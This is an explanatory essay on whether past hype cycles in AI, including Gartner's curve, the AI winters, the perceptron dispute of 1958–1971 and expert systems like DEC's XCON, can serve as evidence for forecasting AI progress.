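# Past hype cycles in neural networks and automation as evidence for forecasting AI progress

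## What counts as a hype cycle, and how one can be evidence

A hype cycle is a rise in expectations and investment around a technology, followed by disappointment and sometimes by later success. Artificial intelligence (AI) has been through several since its founders met at Dartmouth College in 1956. People first put their hopes in programs that reasoned by rules of logic and in early neural networks, which imitated nerve cells. In the 1980s they turned to expert systems, which apply hand-written if-then rules taken from human specialists. Meanwhile, makers of programming tools promised businesses that they would need far fewer programmers. An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and public interest in it fall sharply.

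A common argument is that people have oversold AI before, so present expectations are probably too high. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) encountered this argument while studying old predictions on behalf of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and tried to work out whether forecasters should adjust their forecasts because of it. The usual reply is that the present case is different. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, give a version of this reply for software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. In 1996 one researcher warned that an information business which ignored agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri", then conceded a few years later that expectations had been too high. In December 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted that agents would take over the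 logic of business software. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen decline to infer from the earlier disappointment that Nadella's prediction will fail too, since computing infrastructure has changed a great deal and neural networks also went through several hype cycles before their breakthrough in the 2010s.

Both positions are too vague to settle anything. The sceptic has not said which past cases count or what went wrong in them. The believer points to a difference between this boom and earlier ones, but people could do the same in every earlier boom, and the difference matters only if it bears on why the earlier technology stalled.

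### Five things that "hype" runs together

Part of the trouble is the word. Someone who calls a period a boom or a bust may have any of these in mind:

- the promise, meaning what researchers, sellers and reporters said the technology would do, and by when;
- the capability, meaning what the systems actually did, especially on ordinary tasks outside a demonstration;
- use, meaning how many people and organisations relied on them;
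- investment, from governments or from companies;
- research activity, meaning how many people worked on the subject and how much they published.

Excitement, use and research can each rise or fall without the others. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003), a guide from the technology consultancy Gartner, says that text messaging spread with little fanfare. It also says that excitement typically peaks when almost nobody has adopted the technology and the products, if any exist, are poor. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen show from publication data that academics wrote heavily about the Semantic Web, a plan to make web pages readable by reasoning programs, between 2000 and 2010, a period that popular histories of AI describe as a winter.

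Most AI forecasts are about capability or use. A fall in investment is evidence about either only if funders cut spending because the systems did not work, and funders have other reasons to cut spending.

### Symbolic AI and neural networks

Symbolic AI is AI built from explicit rules and logical symbols written by people. For example, a program that proves theorems starts from axioms, applies rules of inference to produce new statements, and searches them for the one it needs. Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon all favoured this approach. They founded the three leading American AI laboratories and were among the first ten recipients of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The weak point of symbolic AI was the search. When researchers applied computational complexity theory to planning, game playing and reasoning, they kept finding problems that were NP-complete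 or worse, meaning that no known method solves every case without the amount of computation becoming unmanageable as the problem grows. Success on small examples was therefore little assurance that a method would work on large ones.

A neural network is a program made of simple connected units. Each unit adds up its inputs, weighted by the strength of each connection, and passes a signal on. Programmers don't write the network's rules; training on examples adjusts the weights until the outputs come closer to the right answers. In a network with several layers, the standard training tool is backpropagation, a method that computes how each weight should change to reduce the error. The finished network is hard to interpret because its knowledge is stored in numbers that people cannot easily read. Today's large language models are neural networks, while expert systems used a different method.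 The failure of expert systems is therefore a weaker precedent for what AI can do now, but it is still a fair precedent for how researchers, sellers and investors behave when they are excited.

### Reference classes, base rates and likelihood ratios

Forecasting from history takes three ideas, which a kitchen renovation can illustrate. Suppose a builder promises to finish your kitchen in six weeks. The reference class is the set of past cases you compare the new one to, such as this builder's earlier kitchens. The base rate is the share of that class with a given outcome, so if three of the last ten kitchens were finished on time, the base rate is 30%. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable a piece of evidence is if the outcome will happen as if it won't. If the cupboards arrived in the first week in two thirds of the on-time jobs and one third of the late ones, their arrival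 in the first week of your job has a likelihood ratio of two and should make you somewhat more hopeful. If the builder sounds equally confident with every customer, that confidence has a likelihood ratio of one and shouldn't change your estimate.

If enthusiasts talk the same way before successes as before failures, their enthusiasm isn't evidence for either outcome, and a sceptic can't refute a claim just by pointing to the excitement around it. The sceptical argument has to rest on a base rate, meaning how often similar claims have come true, and that rate depends on which claims are counted as similar. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), observes that experts of the 1960s were also too optimistic about computer graphics, databases, scientific computing and communication by computer, and that engineers eventually met and surpassed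 those predictions. The early AI methods conspicuously did not deliver. A forecaster who classes a new claim as "computing" will therefore start from a higher base rate of success than one who classes it as "AI", and I doubt that any rule can determine in advance which class is right.

The deadline a forecaster sets matters as much, because neural networks count as a failure if judged in 1975 but as a success if judged in 2020.

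### Gartner's curve

The phrase "hype cycle" became common largely because of a chart that Gartner introduced in 1995. The chart divides the life of a technology into five phases. An "innovation trigger", often a laboratory result with no usable product, sets off publicity. Expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", then drop into a "trough of disillusionment" as trials fail and suppliers go out of business. On the "slope of enlightenment", better products appear and firms learn what the technology is good for. On the "plateau of productivity", mainstream adoption takes off. Linden and Fenn estimate that often well under 5% of the potential market has adopted the technology when the slope begins, and about 30% when the plateau begins. They estimate that the full cycle takes five to eight years for an ordinary technology and one to two decades for a slow one.

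The hype cycle model combines two curves. One is excitement, which rises and falls in a bell shape. The other is the technology's maturity, which follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. Their sum gives the familiar hump, dip and gentle climb. The model fills a gap left by the older S-curve of adoption. Shi and Herniman (2023) point out in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* that the adoption curve has little or no predictive power until adoption begins, and decisions about young technologies come earlier than that.

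The hype cycle allows so many exceptions that it can fit almost any history after the fact. Linden and Fenn wrote that most technologies would "inevitably" pass through overenthusiasm and disillusionment, because people are the constant in the equation. But their guide also describes "fast-track" technologies that skip both peak and trough, "ghosts" that work but find too few buyers, technologies that die before the plateau, and "phoenixes", including AI, that cycle repeatedly between enthusiasm and disillusionment. Knowing in 2003 that AI was a phoenix would not have helped a reader predict when it would stop being one.

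It is also unclear what the chart measures. The vertical axis is labeled "visibility" on the 2003 chart, but Gartner now describes it as expectations, and a scandal can raise visibility while lowering expectations. Shi and Herniman count this ambiguity among the model's main weaknesses. Gartner's analysts place each technology on the chart by consensus, without a published formula.

Researchers who tested the curve have mostly supported a weaker claim. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's own technology databases for hype cycles and found incongruities in the company's reports. They kept the idea that expectations can peak, collapse and recover, but suggested looking for those patterns within existing life-cycle models, without necessarily keeping Gartner's model. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* extended the investor Michael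 Mullany's 2016 work by tracing technologies through decades of Gartner's placements. It estimated that perhaps a fifth go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption, and found that many others came into wide use without following that path. The estimate is rough because the placements are Gartner's own judgements. By contrast, Shi and Herniman cite a study of several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, which found signs of hype dynamics in all three technologies it followed.

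Hype followed by disappointment is a recurring pattern, but the full curve seems to occur in only a minority of cases, because a peak doesn't always lead to a trough, or a trough to a recovery.

### Why winters are hard to count

If the curve is not a law, one could instead count how often AI has collapsed. The standard count begins with two official reports, but neither is a clear example of a collapse.

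The first concerned machine translation. By 1964 the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had paid for about a decade of work on translating foreign texts, mainly Russian, by computer. They wanted independent advice, so the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC concluded in *Language and Machines* (1966) that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human help, and that none was "in immediate prospect". After eight years of work, Georgetown University's project still needed people to correct its output in 1962, which made the result slower and more expensive than ordinary translation. In one test, readers of uncorrected machine translations in physics worked 21% more slowly than readers of human translations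 and scored 29% lower on comprehension. Readers of corrected machine translations still scored 13% lower on comprehension.

ALPAC also printed sentences from a demonstration that Georgetown and IBM gave in 1954. They read better than the samples from ten years later, because the 1954 system handled only simple or selected text. The committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, a historical review, objects that it was unfair to compare a tiny purpose-built demonstration with general systems working on unprepared text, two of which were still prototypes. That objection seems right as a judgement on the engineers, but for a forecaster the comparison is the most useful thing in the committee's report, because it shows the gap between results on selected and ordinary text, which could not be seen from the demonstration.

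ALPAC's case rested on the supply of translators as well as on capability. The committee found no shortage. About 500 translators were looking for work through the US Employment Service, which had no requests for a full-time one. The committee's members still wanted computer research on language to continue, and Pierce recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, to fund science rather than immediate applications.

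The decline after the committee's report was severe, but investment, research and use changed at different times. Hutchins writes that substantial American funding for machine translation stopped for about twenty years and that interest in the subject became almost shameful. Nelson (1967), reporting in *Science*, could name only a few institutions that still had projects. Yet Wayne State University carried on until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975, while projects at Harvard, Michigan and Washington had ended before the committee reported. Georgetown received no funding after 1963, though by then its systems were in use at laboratories in Tennessee and Italy.

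The second report, *Artificial Intelligence*, was a 1973 British survey by Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician. It described how the field looked to a lay person after two months of reading and conversation. Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain, but opposed funding the ambitious work meant to join the two into a general science of machine intelligence. McCarthy, in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, wrote that the Science Research Council, which funded British university science, wanted help deciding on grant requests. But Haigh writes that the council commissioned the survey specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. If Haigh is right, the council wanted to cut funding before it had Lighthill's findings, and the cut is weaker evidence of what AI could do. The council did let the other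 side respond in the published volume, the *Lighthill Report* of Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), which includes comments by four scientists, Michie among them.

In many histories, the downturn in AI spread from Britain to the United States. Haigh thinks it is unclear how, or even whether, an attack on one controversial laboratory could have caused that, and offers another explanation. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) had reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, and its contracts had no competitive review or fixed deliverables. In 1973 Congress, worried during the Vietnam War about military influence over universities, barred the agency from funding work without a direct military purpose. That would have reduced funding for basic AI research whether or not the programs were improving.

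Haigh then asks whether the field shrank at all. Membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), was 1,241 when Lighthill's survey appeared, about twice the 1969 figure. By mid-1978, after the supposedly worst years of the first winter, it had reached 3,500, or one in every eleven ACM members. Total ACM membership grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books through the 1970s.

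These figures count interested people, and they rule out a general collapse of interest. They do not show that the programs worked, and the few famous laboratories that had depended on ARPA money, whose members later wrote the memoirs, may still have suffered real hardship. Haigh presents the figures as a first step and accepts that a true winter came in the late 1980s. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who also wrote a history of the field, goes further. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", with promising applications keeping total funding up. Others remember a loss of confidence in the same period. Danny Hillis found MIT's laboratory in "explosive growth" in 1974, but when he returned as a graduate student a few years later, he found that the simple demonstrations did not extend to larger problems.

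Sources disagree about the number of winters as well as their dates. Wikipedia lists two major ones, 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen collected sixteen illustrations of AI's history, put them on a common scale of "temperature", and found the years from 1995 to 2010 shown as a winter too. Their scale measures what illustrators drew rather than funding or results. They argue that a single temperature for the whole field is misleading, because AI is a changing collection of techniques that each rise and fall separately.

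The promises changed as well. Muehlhauser concluded that hopes for human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people, peaked between 1956 and 1973. He found that few experts afterwards saw it as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow programs that businesses could use. The two AI winters therefore provide two cases of people overselling AI, but only one in which they expected human-level AI within a few decades.

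## The perceptron, 1958–1971

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, developed the perceptron, the best-known neural network of those early years. He thought digital computers were a poor model of the brain because specialists had to prepare every problem for them. He wanted a machine that would form its own categories from visual input and store memories across many connections. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) used technical papers and interviews with participants to reconstruct the history of the project and the dispute it started.

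### How a perceptron learns

In a perceptron, a grid of sensory units registers light. Fixed connections, wired largely at random, carry the signals to association units, each of which fires if enough of its inputs are on. Adjustable connections lead from the association units to a response unit, which gives the answer. Training changes only this last set of connections, so researchers call the perceptron a single-layer network.

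The response unit does a small sum. Each input v is 1 if the association unit is firing and 0 if it isn't. The unit multiplies each input by the weight w of its connection, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold t:

output = 1 if w1v1 + w2v2 + … + wnvn ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

To train the machine, someone shows it a pattern and checks the answer. If the answer is correct, the weights stay the same. If the unit gave 0 and should have given 1, the rule adds a small fixed amount to the weight of every input that was on. If it gave 1 and should have given 0, the rule subtracts that amount instead. Inputs that were off keep their weights, since they didn't affect the answer.

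Suppose a unit has three inputs with weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and a threshold of 0.5. A pattern turns on the first and third inputs. The total is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, below the threshold, so the unit outputs 0. If the correct output was 1 and the step size is 0.2, the first weight rises to 0.4 and the third to 0.3, while the second stays at 0.6. The same pattern now totals 0.7, so the unit outputs 1. The change may make the output wrong for another pattern, so the trainer has to go through the whole set repeatedly. The same rule can adjust the threshold if one treats it as an extra weight on an input that is always on.

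According to Rosenblatt's convergence theorem of 1960, if some setting of the weights classifies every training pattern correctly, the rule will reach such a setting in a finite number of steps, whatever the starting weights, as long as every pattern keeps recurring. Marvin Minsky, who became the perceptron's chief critic, said he did not believe this at first and came to admire Rosenblatt for guessing it.

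The theorem applies only if some setting of the weights solves the task, and for many tasks none does. It also doesn't guarantee correct answers on patterns outside the training set. In 1962 Rosenblatt still listed as open questions how fast a perceptron learns and how likely a given problem is to have a solution.

### The Mark I

Rosenblatt's group built a perceptron in hardware, the Mark I, at the end of the 1950s with money from the Office of Naval Research (ONR), the US Navy's science funder. The machine filled a room. It had 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid, 512 association units and eight response units. An association unit could take signals from up to 40 sensors. Each adjustable weight was a potentiometer, a variable resistor, turned by its own small motor.

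A perceptron of this kind could learn to tell triangles from squares, but only if the examples of each shape fell on nearly the same part of the grid, because it classified shapes by how much they overlapped with earlier examples. A square on the left and a square on the right activated different sensors, so learning to recognise one did not help the machine recognise the other. Rosenblatt acknowledged this in his papers.

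Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, took his own learning device to Rosenblatt's laboratory and solved a small problem with it. He told Olazaran that Rosenblatt's group "had a hell of a time" getting the Mark I to solve the same problem. Widrow blamed the Mark I's random wiring, which he thought broke up any structure in the pattern. He was a competitor recalling the event decades later, but other engineers reached the same view of the wiring. A group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) replaced it with hand-designed filters after biologists found that a cat's visual system detects lines and edges in an orderly way.

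### The 1958 announcement

In July 1958, before the perceptron machine was built, Rosenblatt and ONR presented the project to the press in Washington, using a simulation on the Weather Bureau's IBM 704 computer. The program's task was to identify whether a square, placed at random, was on the left or right of a field. It was correct 97 times in 100, and Rosenblatt said that it had learned the difference after thirty or forty squares.

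The task suited a machine that relies on overlap between images, because squares on the left mostly activate sensors on the left. The program would have failed if the organisers had scattered squares and triangles of similar size over both sides and asked it to tell the shapes apart.

The New York Times reported, in a sentence people still quote, that the Navy expected a machine that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself" and be aware of its own existence. According to a second Times article, Rosenblatt predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that printed pages, handwriting and spoken commands were within reach. One further step, which he called difficult, would let a machine hear speech in one language and instantly translate it into another. The New Yorker itself called the perceptron the first serious rival to the human brain.

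Rosenblatt later complained that the popular press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and cited an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. He had a point, but he contributed to the hype himself when he described the perceptron in a 1959 paper as "capable of having original ideas". His predictions were more specific than the Navy's and mostly concerned perception, but they still went far beyond a program that could tell left from right. Neither New York Times report, as Olazaran quotes them, gave a date for any of these predictions, so nobody could later say exactly when they had failed.

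Marshall Yovits, who managed the grant at ONR, defended the publicity. He said a government funder needs public support and gets it by telling people about good work. That reasonably explains why the event took place, but it also makes the announcement weak evidence of what perceptrons could do. A recent article in The Conversation compares the Navy's words with today's claims for AI as a warning. In 1958 the demonstration itself was a better warning, because both newspaper readers and scientists could see that telling left from right was far from recognizing faces and names.

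Rosenblatt was more sober with specialists. His 1962 book, *Principles of Neurodynamics*, listed fifteen unsolved problems. He found two especially baffling: separating a figure from its background, and recognising relations and abstract concepts, such as one object being inside another. He wrote that researchers had made little progress on either.

### What one unit cannot compute

Some tasks are impossible for a single unit however long one trains it. The simplest is exclusive-or, which has two inputs and should give 1 when exactly one of them is on. The proof takes four lines, one for each combination of inputs:

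- With both inputs off the total is 0 and the answer should be 0, so t must be greater than 0.
- With only the first input on the answer should be 1, so w1 ≥ t.
- With only the second input on the answer should be 1, so w2 ≥ t.
- With both inputs on the answer should be 0, so w1 + w2 < t.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w1 + w2 ≥ 2t, which is greater than t because t is positive. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no weights satisfy all four.

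Adding one intermediate unit solves the problem. This unit takes both inputs with weights of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both are on. The output unit takes the two inputs directly, also with weights of 1, and the intermediate unit with a weight of −2. Its threshold is 0.5. With one input on, the output unit's total is 1, so it fires. With both on, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it stays off.

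J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks in a 1961 review, eight years before *Perceptrons*, the book usually credited with showing those limits. Hawkins also knew that networks with more layers could compute any logical function, but he wrote that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate layers.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who joined him at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1963, spent years turning their doubts about perceptrons into theorems, which they published in 1969 as *Perceptrons*. The book deals with machines that have association units in front of the response unit, so its theorems go well beyond exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert asked how many points of the grid each association unit needs as input. The design was attractive because it could combine local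 evidence from units that each used only a few points. If a unit needs nearly all the points, that unit has to solve the hard part of the problem itself.

Minsky and Papert proved that to compute parity (whether the number of lit points is odd or even), a perceptron needs at least one association unit that sees the entire grid. For connectedness (whether a figure is all in one piece), the number of points a unit must see grows with the grid, reaching many hundreds on a grid of 100 by 100 points.

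They also gave a version of the connectedness proof for machines whose association units each see one small patch. It has the same structure as the exclusive-or proof. It uses a long figure in two pieces, with ends too far apart for any unit to see both. Redrawing either end alone joins the pieces, but redrawing both leaves the figure in two pieces. If the perceptron classes the original and the two joined versions correctly, each single change must raise the response unit's total to the threshold or above. Because no unit sees both ends, making both changes raises the total higher still, so the perceptron wrongly classes the fourth drawing as connected.

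Minsky and Papert added that an ordinary serial computer could settle both questions with a short program and very little memory. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people can't see parity either, since nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. That is a good answer if the goal is to model human perception, as Rosenblatt's was. It is less convincing as a reply to the broader weakness behind the connectedness result, because people routinely separate figures from backgrounds and perceptrons could not.

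The book proved no such results about networks with several trained layers. Minsky and Papert wrote that they saw no reason to suppose the perceptron's virtues would carry over to them, and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They allowed that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem. Block objected that perceptron researchers had always regarded the single-layer machine as a temporary step, and that Minsky and Papert had treated it as the final design.

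### Whether the book ended the research

The Open University writes that *Perceptrons* is often credited with ending the perceptron's generous funding. Minsky took some of that credit in an interview published in 1981, saying that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 and that the book "put a stop to those".

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proved in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute any logical function, including exclusive-or. Minsky's 1954 doctoral thesis described networks that computed particular logical functions, and electrical engineers studied multilayer threshold circuits as a subject in its own right. *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks* (Liu, 2024) shows that this history rules out the crudest version of the story, in which researchers gave up on neural networks because they learned that a perceptron can't compute exclusive-or.

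Two of the three main American groups had left by about 1966, which is evidence against a better version of the story, in which the theorems as a whole persuaded people to leave.

The largest machine built by Widrow's group, the Madaline, had 1,000 adjustable weights in one layer, followed by a second layer with fixed connections. The group tried repeatedly to train both layers together but never succeeded, and Widrow told Olazaran that this failure was why he stopped. Meanwhile, his learning rule for a single unit was proving useful in antennas that could tune out interference, and engineers at Bell Laboratories were putting adaptive filters into telephone systems, so Widrow turned to that work instead.

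The SRI group had a bigger machine, Minos, with 6,600 adjustable weights and funding from the US Army. In one test it had to sort 75 slides of military map symbols into 15 categories. A projector fault ended the experiment after 75 passes through the set, when Minos was still making about five errors per pass on the slides it had trained on. Charles Rosen, who led the group, recalled that everyone knew training more than one layer was the critical problem and that they never solved it. When the money ran out, Rosen's team hired one of Minsky's former students to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and began work on a robot called Shakey.

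The campaign against perceptrons was well under way before Minsky and Papert's book appeared in 1969. Minsky had published his main objections in 1961, and he and Rosenblatt argued at conferences in front of large audiences. Rosen said that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Money was part of the quarrel. Minsky told Olazaran that perceptron researchers were seeking funds for bigger machines while getting nowhere, and that this was when he and Papert set out to establish what such machines could do. Papert later admitted that the research was driven partly by "some hostility" and by a wish to stop money going into misleading work. Nils Nilsson, who joined the SRI group in 1961, remembered a colleague there warning him that neural networks were premature and could harm his reputation. It's hard to say how many people the campaign persuaded who would not have been persuaded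 anyway by the machines' poor results.

Funding heavily favoured symbolic AI. According to the historian James Fleck, whom Olazaran cites, the Pentagon's research agency ARPA provided some 75% of American funding for AI in the ten years from 1964, and it concentrated the money and the computers in a few symbolic AI centres. Marvin Denicoff, an official at ONR, put his office's funds at $40,000 or $50,000, against hundreds of thousands or even millions from ARPA. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before *Perceptrons* appeared, because he was offering science and no large practical payoff. Richard O'Brien, Rosenblatt's head of division at Cornell University, said in 1971 that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until recently, and had lost the money because of the Mansfield Amendment, a clause in the Pentagon's 1970 budget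 that restricted research to work of direct military relevance. The two men disagreed about the amount and the timing, but neither blamed *Perceptrons*.

More money might not have helped. Yovits thought a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the day. Rosenblatt did build a bigger one, Tobermory, a speech recogniser with four layers and 12,000 weights. Liu notes that by the time Tobermory was finished, in 1967, ordinary computers could simulate such networks faster than special hardware could run them. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons until he died in a sailing accident in July 1971.

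Olazaran concludes that the critics won by gathering stronger allies, not because their case was compelling in itself. He is persuasive about the conjecture on multilayer networks, which was only an opinion. But his own interviews suggest that the technical failure mattered more than his theory allows. Widrow, Rosen and Nilsson all said in 1989 that they had been unable to train a second layer. They had no obvious reason to invent this, since neural networks were back in fashion and it would have been easier to blame Minsky. The book probably mattered most in the 1970s, when it gave newcomers a respectable reason to avoid the subject.

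### What a forecaster could have known in 1969

A careful reader in 1969 had enough evidence to reject the predictions of 1958, at least for the near future. The best machines made errors on a few dozen map symbols, and their builders had turned to other work. Even Block, defending the perceptron, conceded that no existing one could "begin to compete with a mouse". Without reading any theorems, one could have correctly forecast that neural networks would not recognise faces or translate speech within ten years.

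The longer forecast depended on whether anyone would find a practical way to train networks with several layers. Everyone in the field knew that these networks could represent the functions a single unit could not. The groups that looked for a training method had failed, and failure is more likely if no method exists than if one does, so it was fair to become more pessimistic. How much more is a matter of judgement, but the likelihood ratio can't have been very large, because only a few small teams had searched, for less than a decade.

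The researchers had also tried much the same approaches, using units that switched abruptly from 0 to 1 at the threshold. With such units, a small change to an early weight usually has no effect on the answer but occasionally flips it, so the error is little help in deciding which way to move the weight. Widrow later said that backpropagation, the method that eventually worked, would have failed on his units because it needs smooth ones. Smooth units were conceivable at the time, since Rosenblatt's 1962 book discusses units with continuous outputs. A forecaster who asked the researchers what they had not yet tried might have heard about them.

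Minsky and Papert proved limits on one-layer machines and guessed that neural networks in general were limited too. They labeled this a guess and invited others to test it, but readers could easily mistake it for a proven result because it appeared alongside so many proofs. The guess was wrong. The proofs still hold, but they did not apply to the networks that succeeded later, which had more than one trained layer.

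## Expert systems and the government programmes around them, 1980–1993

Symbolic AI received most of the funding in the 1970s, but its programs, much like the perceptron, worked only on small, tidy problems. The best known was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT for a 1971 thesis. It obeyed typed English commands about blocks on a simulated table and answered questions about what it had done. Winograd later conceded that the famous sample dialogue followed a careful script and that the program was unreliable even within its world of blocks. Thomas Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that researchers learned from the decade that a useful program needed a great deal of knowledge about its subject as well as better reasoning methods.

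Edward Feigenbaum, a professor at Stanford University, built expert systems by picking a narrow job, finding people who did it well, and writing down what they knew as if-then rules. His group's first expert system, Dendral, worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. A later one, MYCIN, diagnosed blood infections. Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a skilled professional, which made expert systems attractive to companies short of specialists.

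### How an expert system works

An expert system keeps its rules separate from the inference engine, the program that applies them. The engine compares the rules with the facts of a case and carries out a rule that fits. It contains no knowledge of subjects such as medicine or chemistry, so Feigenbaum's group could remove the medical rules from MYCIN and offer the rest, under the name Emycin, as a "shell" for other people to fill with their own rules.

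MYCIN's engine worked backwards from a possible diagnosis. It found the rules that would establish the diagnosis and asked the doctor for the facts those rules required. The engine of XCON, the most famous commercial expert system, worked forwards from the facts it had. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used XCON to prepare customers' orders for its VAX-11/780 minicomputer. Customers could choose from 420 components, and a typical machine contained about 90. Orders often left out parts that the machine needed to run. XCON added them and drew diagrams showing technicians where each component went.

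John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the program, which he called R1. His paper *R1* (McDermott, 1980) translates two of the program's rules into English. The chain below begins with a shortened version of one of them, about a circuit board that connects several terminals to the computer. The other three rules in the chain are invented for this example.

1. If the task is placing boards, and the next board is a terminal board with no panel space, and enough slots are free, then switch to the task of checking panel space.
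2. If the task is checking panel space, and no panel has room, then add a panel to the order.
3. If the task is checking panel space, and a panel has room, then reserve the space for the board and go back to placing boards.
4. If the task is placing boards, and the next board is a terminal board with panel space, and enough slots are free, then put the board in those slots and mark them as used.

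Suppose a customer orders a terminal board but forgets the panel. The engine keeps a list of facts about the order and compares every rule's conditions with it. At first only rule 1 fits, and carrying it out changes the task. Rule 2 then fits because there is no panel, so the engine adds one. The new panel makes rule 3 fit, which reserves the space and changes the task back. Rule 1 no longer applies because the board has its panel space, so rule 4 puts the board in place. Nobody wrote down that sequence, and if the customer had remembered the panel, the engine would have gone straight from rule 1 to rule 3. On a real order, XCON carried out about a thousand rules in two and a half minutes of computer time.

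The people who wrote such rules called themselves knowledge engineers. They interviewed specialists, drafted rules, ran them on test cases, traced each mistake to the rule behind it, and asked the specialist what the rule had missed. McDermott began in December 1978 with two manuals and five or six days of instruction. Four months later he had fewer than 200 rules about VAX machines, enough for the simplest orders. He spent the next four months showing the program's output to DEC's experts. When one objected, he found the rule responsible and either changed its conditions or split it in two, so that it no longer treated different situations alike. The number of VAX rules almost tripled. By June 1980 the program had 772 rules, of which 480 dealt with configuration and the rest with more general matters.

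In late 1979 six experts checked XCON's work on 50 orders, spending an hour or two on each, and found 12 errors in its knowledge. McDermott corrected the rules and ran the orders again, and XCON configured all of them correctly. This is weak evidence of how it would handle new orders, because he had just fixed the rules to suit these 50. But DEC's factories put the program to regular use, and by the middle of 1980 it had configured over 500 more orders.

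XCON seldom had to try something, fail and go back, because at nearly every step the facts it already had were enough to choose an acceptable next move. The one exception was the sequence of boards along a particular connector, where it sometimes had to try several arrangements. On average, three different rules could follow any given rule, so a program that had to explore all the alternatives would have run into the explosion of possibilities that had defeated earlier symbolic AI. Many other jobs could not be solved step by step in this way, so anyone hoping to repeat McDermott's success needed to check whether theirs could.

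### What it took to keep XCON running

DEC soon learned that it had to keep maintaining the university's program after installing it. Stephen Polit, a member of DEC's AI staff, describes the handover in *R1 And Beyond*. Most of the engineers in the maintenance group were not AI experts, and none knew OPS-4, the Carnegie Mellon language in which McDermott had written the rules. They needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could take over. By then XCON had about 1,000 rules, and when Polit published his account, around the end of 1984, it had 2,500. He thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

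XCON's rule base kept growing. Feigenbaum's few hundred rules had been enough to start the job, but the program needed far more to keep doing it. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) put the total at 6,200 rules and estimated that about half of them changed every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, four times as many as the whole program contained in 1980.

XCON grew partly because it succeeded. DEC extended it from one model to every VAX-11 computer it made in the United States, and each new product needed new rules. The rules were also hard to change because they depended on one another in ways that nobody had written down. In the chain above, rule 4 works only because rule 3 leaves a particular fact on the list. If an engineer rewrites rule 3 to record the panel space differently, rule 4 will never apply, yet rule 3 contains no reference to rule 4.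 A careful reader can spot this connection among four rules, but with several thousand it is very difficult to tell what a change will break. Soloway and colleagues found that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to alter. DEC had begun writing a successor in a new language, RIME, designed to make maintenance easier.

By 1989, according to Haigh, DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain all its internal expert systems, including XCON. The best-known figure for savings comes from DEC's claim that XCON and a related system together saved it over $40 million a year. A textbook passage that Muehlhauser quotes credits the whole sum to XCON, but *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of teaching notes from Middlesex University, gives $25 million for XCON alone, which is probably the safer figure for that program. DEC sold computers and tools to AI developers, so it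 had a reason to advertise its results.

XCON looks like a good investment even with a high estimate of its maintenance costs. If each of the 59 staff had cost DEC $200,000 a year, the total would have been about $12 million a year. But DEC could spread that expense over many orders. XCON had processed 80,000 by 1986, with 95–98% accuracy, according to the Middlesex notes. Few companies had a single decision that was both so frequent and so expensive to get wrong.

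XCON's subject also suited an expert system, because DEC decided which components existed and every one of them had an entry in the program's database. In most professions, unforeseen cases keep turning up. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), which compares the expert systems boom with the present one, describes the systems as brittle, meaning that their results became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. Those rules covered only the situations that someone had thought to mention in an interview. A doctor who meets a strange case can fall back on general knowledge of the body and of everyday life, but a program with rules only for infections would treat a fever as a clue to an infection even if the patient had been working all day in the sun. The program could not learn from the mistake, so a knowledge engineer had to find it and write another rule.

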